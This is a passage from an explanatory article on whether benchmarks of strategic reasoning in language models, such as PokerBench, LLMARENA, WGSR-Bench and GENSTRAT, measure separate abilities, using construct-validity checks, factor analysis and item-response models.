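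Finally, a model may not use the information at all. When Llama's efficiency stayed at 0.53, the model may have failed to understand the program, or understood it but failed to find a good response. The descriptions were probably clear enough, because independent readers who saw only the descriptions of Claude's programs correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 situations that Shadarevian and colleagues sampled. Asking Llama for the same predictions would show whether it understood the descriptions.

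Giving the model a false description of its opponent is another way to check whether it uses the description. If a model holding the Queen folds when told that its opponent never bluffs, and calls when told that its opponent bets every Jack, it is using the description. If it makes the same choice both times, it probably isn't, so its failure to improve with a true description doesn't show that it already understood its opponent.

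## Whether the components are separate abilities

A set of questions labelled "opponent modelling" may test reading, arithmetic or knowledge of the game instead. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is named after, and researchers have begun to question it for many AI benchmarks. Sattiraju cites several examples. Models' accuracy dropped substantially when Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) altered the symbols and numbers in GSM8K's mathematics questions, which suggests that the original scores partly reflected familiar patterns rather than mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed eleven mainstream benchmarks and found measurement weaknesses throughout the field.

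In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check construct validity, which is to test each ability by at least two methods and compare the correlations. Two tests of the same ability should agree with each other more than with tests of another ability. Suppose that researchers test many models on situational awareness and opponent modelling, using both a quiz and answers scored during play. These invented correlations show three results they might get:

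| Pair of tests | Separate abilities | Format matters most | One shared ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation quiz, situation during play | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Opponent quiz, opponent during play | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Situation quiz, opponent quiz | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Situation during play, opponent during play | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the first column supports scoring the two components separately. In the second, the tests mainly measure how well a model does on quizzes or how well it answers during play. In the third, a model's score on any one test predicts its scores on all the others equally well, so the component labels add no information.

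### Why WGSR-Bench can't settle the question

Nobody can calculate these correlations for WGSR-Bench, because its three parts list different models.

The scales of the three parts also differ. On the opponent questions, the least experienced group of volunteers averaged 77.9 and the elite group 85.5, a gap of about 8 points. On the policy questions, the same groups averaged 45.0 and 92.3, a gap of about 47 points. DeepSeek R1's 49.1 on the opponent questions and GPT-4.1's 60.0 on the policy questions therefore don't show that models are better at planning than at reading opponents. The scoring methods differ too, since the policy scores come partly from an LLM judge and the opponent scores from answers that are either right or wrong.

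Even if the same models had taken all three parts, the parts would still differ in format as well as in the component they test. The situation questions use pictures and multiple choice, and many of the policy questions ask for a written plan. A model could do well on one part and badly on another because of the format alone.

The opponent questions include two tasks meant to measure the same component, inferring an opponent's preferences and predicting its actions from them. R1 had the highest average of the three models on the first task and the lowest on the second. These results give no evidence that the tasks measure the same thing, though three models are far too few to show that they don't.

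The human volunteers' individual scores could have provided better evidence, but Yin and colleagues published only group averages and don't report whether the same people took every part. With about 150 people, a correlation of 0.5 between two parts would have a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.61. But individual scores would show only how the abilities are related in people, which may differ from how they are related in language models.

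### Finding abilities in a table of answers

*Factor analysis* starts with a table of scores and looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some of the scores rise and fall together. It treats the score of model *i* on test *j* as

*xᵢⱼ* = *λⱼ*₁*fᵢ*₁ + … + *λⱼₖfᵢₖ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where the *f*s are the model's levels on *k* factors, the *λ*s (called loadings) are how strongly the test depends on each factor, and *e* is everything else, including luck. If two tests depend on a single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between the tests will be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

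A single factor doesn't prove there is a single ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general ability was responsible. Godfrey Thomson later showed that many independent abilities could produce the same pattern if each test drew on many of them. Across language models, arithmetic and reading opponents could also be correlated because larger models with more training may be better at both, even if the two have nothing else in common.

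*Item-response models* work with individual questions instead of total scores. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the question's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73% when *α* is 1 and 88% when *α* is 2. This version assumes a single ability, but researchers can give each model several abilities and each question a separate loading on each one.

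They can also decide in advance which abilities each question needs. The table that records these decisions is called a *Q-matrix*, which Tatsuoka introduced in 1983. A Q-matrix for three wargame questions might look like this:

| Question | Situation | Opponent | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side holds the hill? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the red commander like to gamble? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Where should blue attack? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

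A Q-matrix is a hypothesis. If it is right, a statistical model based on the matrix should predict answers not used to fit it better than a model with a single ability does.

### Seven models on PokerBench

In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, Sattiraju tried both approaches on PokerBench's 11,000 solver-labelled decisions. Seven language models answered every question, giving 77,000 answers marked right or wrong. To compare statistical models, he repeatedly hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each model to the rest and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones.

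He began without a Q-matrix and let the number of abilities vary from 1 to 15. One ability gave the best predictions by a wide margin. He then tried five Q-matrices, each assigning every question to exactly one group, and all five predicted the hidden answers better than the single ability.

The table below gives the average natural logarithm of the probability that each method assigned to the actual result, so numbers closer to zero are better. Two simple predictions, calculated for comparison, appear alongside his results:

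| Method | Groups | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1 | −0.88 |
| Grouped by before or after the first shared cards | 2 | −0.79 |
| *Simple prediction: 50% for every answer* | | −0.69 |
| *Simple prediction: the model's overall accuracy* | | −0.67 |
| Grouped by poker skill, labelled by a language model | 8 | −0.61 |
| Grouped by correct action | 4 | −0.60 |
| Grouped by poker skill, labelled by fixed rules | 8 | −0.57 |
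| Grouped by skill and correct action | 11 | −0.55 |

The single-ability method did worse than a coin toss, probably because it had to estimate two numbers for every question from the answers of only five or six models, which made its predictions overconfident. Predicting from each model's overall accuracy alone would have worked much better. The best Q-matrix beats that simple prediction by 0.12 and the single-ability method by 0.34. So grouping the questions does help, but the published comparison makes the benefit look nearly three times as large.

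The groups also may not represent skills. The highest score by any model in any action group was Qwen2.5-7B's on questions where the right answer was to call, but it had the lowest score in each of the other three groups. Sattiraju attributes this to its tendency to call indiscriminately. Its overall accuracy was 27%, close to the 25% that a model would get by always calling. As with the answer habits in tests of opponents' traits, a model can score well on a group of questions that all have the same correct answer just by favouring that answer.

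Habits like this make it easy for groups to improve the predictions. Suppose a model always calls. Based on its overall accuracy, one would give it a 25% chance of being right on every question, for an average log probability of −0.56. With separate scores for each correct action, one could predict perfectly which questions it gets right, although the model has no poker skill. Balanced accuracy would avoid this, because it also counts the calls a model makes when it shouldn't.

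The groups based on poker skills, such as "value betting", "bluff catching" and "folding discipline", have nearly the same problem. In the version labelled by fixed rules, seven of the eight groups have a single correct action for every question in the group. Sattiraju tested whether the skill labels add anything by shuffling them 20 times among questions with the same correct action from the same phase of the game. The real labels fitted the answers better than every shuffled version, so they contain some information beyond the correct action and the phase. That information could still reflect a more specific habit. For example, a model that bets with strong hands and checks with weak ones would do well at value betting and badly at bluffing.

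In another test, he shuffled the language model's skill labels among all the questions. These random groups improved the fit about half as much as the real ones did, so part of the gain comes simply from having eight groups.

The small panel of seven models limits both approaches. With one ability, the statistical model estimates about 22,000 numbers from 77,000 answers, and with six abilities it must estimate more numbers than there are answers. The analysis may therefore favor a single ability only because seven models are too few to distinguish more. Sattiraju draws the same conclusion and recommends repeating the study with dozens of models. That seems feasible, since he cites a study by Truong and colleagues (2025) that used item-response methods on more than 170 models. Poker Arena reports nine skill scores but also tests only seven models, so it has the same difficulty showing which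 scores are distinct.

A Q-matrix that assigns each question one skill can't represent the components of strategic reasoning well either, because choosing a move usually requires all of them. Sattiraju suggests allowing several skills per question as a next step.

### Labelling whole games by ability

Another approach is to choose a game for each ability, or combination of abilities, and treat results in the game as a measure of them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMARENA*, did this with seven games and 14 models, all now long out of date. Their labels amount to a Q-matrix for games. The scores are scaled so that GPT-4, which came first in every game, gets 100:

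| Game | Abilities assigned to it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Spatial reasoning, planning | 80.1 |
| Connect Four | Spatial reasoning, planning | 87.5 |
| Texas hold'em | Numerical reasoning, opponent modelling, risk assessment | 88.7 |
| Undercover (finding the player with a different secret word) | Communication, opponent modelling, collaboration | 78.3 |
| Bargain (dividing a set of items) | Numerical reasoning, communication, opponent modelling | 89.8 |
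| Bid (a sealed auction) | Numerical reasoning, opponent modelling | 61.4 |
| Hanabi (a cooperative card game) | Collaboration, planning, numerical reasoning | 68.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the low scores in Bid and Hanabi that numerical reasoning, opponent modelling and collaboration are especially hard for language models. But hold'em and Bargain, which they also label with numerical reasoning and opponent modelling, have the highest averages. The averages also aren't really comparable across games, because they measure only how far the other models trail GPT-4 on each game's own scale.

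The published scores allow a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's check. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four have identical labels, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.14 across the 14 models. Connect Four has a correlation of 0.45 with Undercover, which shares none of its labels. The four games labelled with opponent modelling have an average correlation of 0.19 with each other and 0.25 with the three other games. With 14 models, these differences could easily be chance, but the scores don't support the labels.

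In one of their more direct tests of these abilities, Chen and colleagues asked seven models playing Undercover to guess the other players' secret words. Qwen-14B guessed at least one word correctly in 2% of cases and Qwen-72B in 66%, yet Qwen-14B scored higher in the game, 88.9 to 63.0. Guessing the words requires a model to interpret what the others say, but winning as the player with the different word mainly requires staying unnoticed, which a model could do by giving vague clues, without understanding the other players.

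### Measuring what a game demands

GENSTRAT replaces such labels with measurements. Shadarevian and colleagues simulated each of its 50 card games with simple computer players and calculated five properties, or axes, before using any results from language models:

| Axis | What makes it high |
|---|---|
| State space | Players can face many different situations |
| Temporal contingency | The best action depends heavily on unseen cards and later play |
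| Opponent dependence | The best action depends heavily on who the opponent is |
| Information | A player loses a lot by ignoring its own cards when it plans |
| Precision | The alternatives closest to the best action are much worse |

The name of a measured axis may not describe what it measures. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a one-move game in which a player bets on a hidden coin toss would have the highest possible temporal contingency. The better bet depends entirely on the coin, but the player has no later moves to plan. The axis therefore mixes hidden information with planning, which most component schemes treat separately.

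For each model, the researchers then ran a regression that relates its strength in each game to the five axes:

strength in the game = average strength + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + *b*₃*z*₃ + *b*₄*z*₄ + *b*₅*z*₅ + remainder

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the game is above or below average on an axis. Each *b*, called a slope, is the predicted change in the model's strength, in chips per game, when that axis rises by one standard deviation and the other four stay the same. Here are the slopes for five of the twelve models:

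| Model | State space | Temporal contingency | Opponent dependence | Information | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.51 | −0.63 | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.01 |

Of the 60 slopes across the twelve models, 11 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and six of those were for temporal contingency. The strongest models tend to extend their lead in games where the best action depends on how the deal unfolds, and the weakest fall further behind.

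GPT-5.4's slope of 0.37 measures how its lead over the other models changes, not how well it plans ahead. A model that planned perfectly in every game would have a slope of zero if its lead stayed the same.

A model's slope also depends on the other models, because the twelve strengths in each game add up to zero. Llama loses 0.63 chips per standard deviation of temporal contingency, so the other eleven models' slopes must average almost +0.06. Removing Llama from the tournament would change their slopes even though they would play the same way.

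Larger stakes can have a similar effect, since doubling every payoff in a game would double every model's lead or deficit. In the eight games that the researchers rate as most complex, the gap between the best and worst models is 1.69 times as wide as in all 50 games. Dividing each game's results by the spread of its payoffs under random play lowers this ratio to 1.35, and dividing by the spread of the actual tournament results lowers it to 1.12.

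The games also differ in ways the axes don't describe, such as rulebook length, which ranges from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters. Games with a larger state space tend to have longer rulebooks. When the researchers added rulebook length to the regression, Llama's slope for state space shrank from −0.51 to −0.20, so much of its apparent difficulty with large games may come from their long instructions. The slopes for temporal contingency hardly changed.

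The earlier simulations showed that the opponent matters little in these games, so we can't learn much about opponent modelling from them. Shadarevian and colleagues also played whole strategies against each other and calculated how much of the variation in results came from the particular pairing of strategies. The pairing accounted for 0.06% of the variation in the median game. When they replaced the original opponent axis with this measure, none of the slopes for opponent dependence was significant.

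### Five axes or six

The choice of axes is partly a matter of judgement. The May 2026 version of GENSTRAT used six axes: state space, temporal depth, information sensitivity, opponent modelling, risk and brittleness. Shadarevian and colleagues have since dropped risk and changed how they measure the others, even those that kept similar names. Yin and colleagues treat attitudes to risk as part of opponent modelling.

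The five new axes and the six earlier ones give similar overall complexity scores for the games (a correlation of 0.79), and seven of the eight most complex games are the same. With the new axes, reasoning about private information and planning ahead go with better results in the games that call for them. But with the earlier axes, the estimates point in the same direction but are smaller, and neither is significant (*p* = 0.10 for private information and 0.30 for planning). Because the finding depends on how researchers define the components, it is weaker evidence that the components are real.

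### One shared pattern

Factor analysis can show whether models' strengths vary across games in patterns that the researchers didn't choose in advance. Shadarevian and colleagues applied it to the table of 12 models and 50 games, after subtracting each model's average and scaling every model's results to the same spread. One factor explained 38% of the remaining variation. In games that score high on this factor, strong models do better relative to their own averages and weak models do worse. The factor correlates with temporal contingency (0.73) and state space (0.65).

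The first factor explained 38%, clearly more than expected from noise (*p* = 0.003). This is less impressive than it sounds, because random noise alone would reach 33% in one table out of 20. A second factor explained 16%, no more than expected by chance if there were only one real factor. Excluding Llama gave similar results.

This factor describes which games exaggerate the differences between models. It isn't a general strategic ability that makes some models better than others, because the researchers had removed the averages. If situation, opponent and policy were separate abilities, and the games needed them in different proportions, one would expect several patterns, with some models gaining in one kind of game and others in another. The researchers found no reliable sign of this, but they caution that 50 games may be too few to detect weaker patterns.

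### Jumps between similar games

If a profile of abilities fully explained how a model plays, the model should do about equally well in games that make similar demands. Shadarevian and colleagues measure how far this fails with what they call *local jaggedness*. They fit a smooth surface that predicts a model's strength from the five axes, predict each game from the other 49, and calculate

*J* = √(variance of the prediction errors − variance expected from sampling noise)

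or zero if the difference is negative. The unit is the spread of a game's payoffs under random play. A *J* of zero means that noise can explain all the errors, and a high *J* means that the model's strength jumps between games that look alike on the axes.

Llama had by far the highest jaggedness, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were between 0.08 and 0.12. On artificial data with no jumps, the method gave 0.03 when strength was constant and 0.11 when strength followed a curve along the temporal axis. The scores of the three stronger models could therefore come from a smooth curve that the method didn't fully capture. The researchers say they can't distinguish differences below about 0.1, so the result is evidence that Llama is more jagged than the three stronger models, but it can't be used to rank those three.

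The axes also leave much of the variation unexplained. The smooth surface accounts for about a third of the differences between games for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, but it accounts for only 1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the rest is noise, especially for models that joined in September and faced a single opponent in most games. But even a perfect score on all five axes would poorly predict how a model will do in a particular new game.

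### The case for a single score

A single score predicts quite well which models will do better in new games. Shadarevian and colleagues used the original 50 games to predict how the models would rank in ten newly generated betting games, and the predicted order had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual order. In ten generated games without betting, the leaderboard had a correlation of 0.83 with the results.

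The researchers then used the same software to build six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten models played them, and their order correlated with the leaderboard at between 0.66 and 0.88 in the individual games and at 0.95 in the combined results. The combined figure is higher because averaging six games cancels both some of the noise and some of the real differences between the games.

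The leaderboard might only show which models are better in general. To check this, the researchers compared it with LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. A *partial correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree after removing what each has in common with a third. With LMArena held fixed, the partial correlation between the leaderboard and the combined results of the six games was 0.90. This suggests that the leaderboard measures something about playing games that LMArena doesn't. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00, so the size of this extra contribution is very uncertain. Some of the agreement may also arise because the shared software presents all the games in a similar way.

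The researchers also gave different models identical prompts. Models of similar overall strength chose the same action more often than models from the same company did. This again suggests that overall strength matters more than the particular strengths and weaknesses that a company's training might produce.

None of this proves that strategic reasoning is a single ability. The invented agents A and B had equal success rates, although A was better at reading situations and B at reading opponents. In a game where the opponent's behaviour doesn't matter, A would do much better than B, which their equal scores wouldn't predict. A single score predicts well when new games need the same mix of abilities as the old ones, or when models that are better at one component are usually better at the others. GENSTRAT's results in a market and a negotiation make the second explanation more plausible for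 the models it tested.

A direct test would be to predict each model's results in new games twice, first from its overall strength alone and then with its component scores added. If the component scores consistently improved the predictions, they would be measuring real differences between models that overall strength misses. The test would need some models with equal overall strength but different component scores, and some games in which reading the opponent matters.
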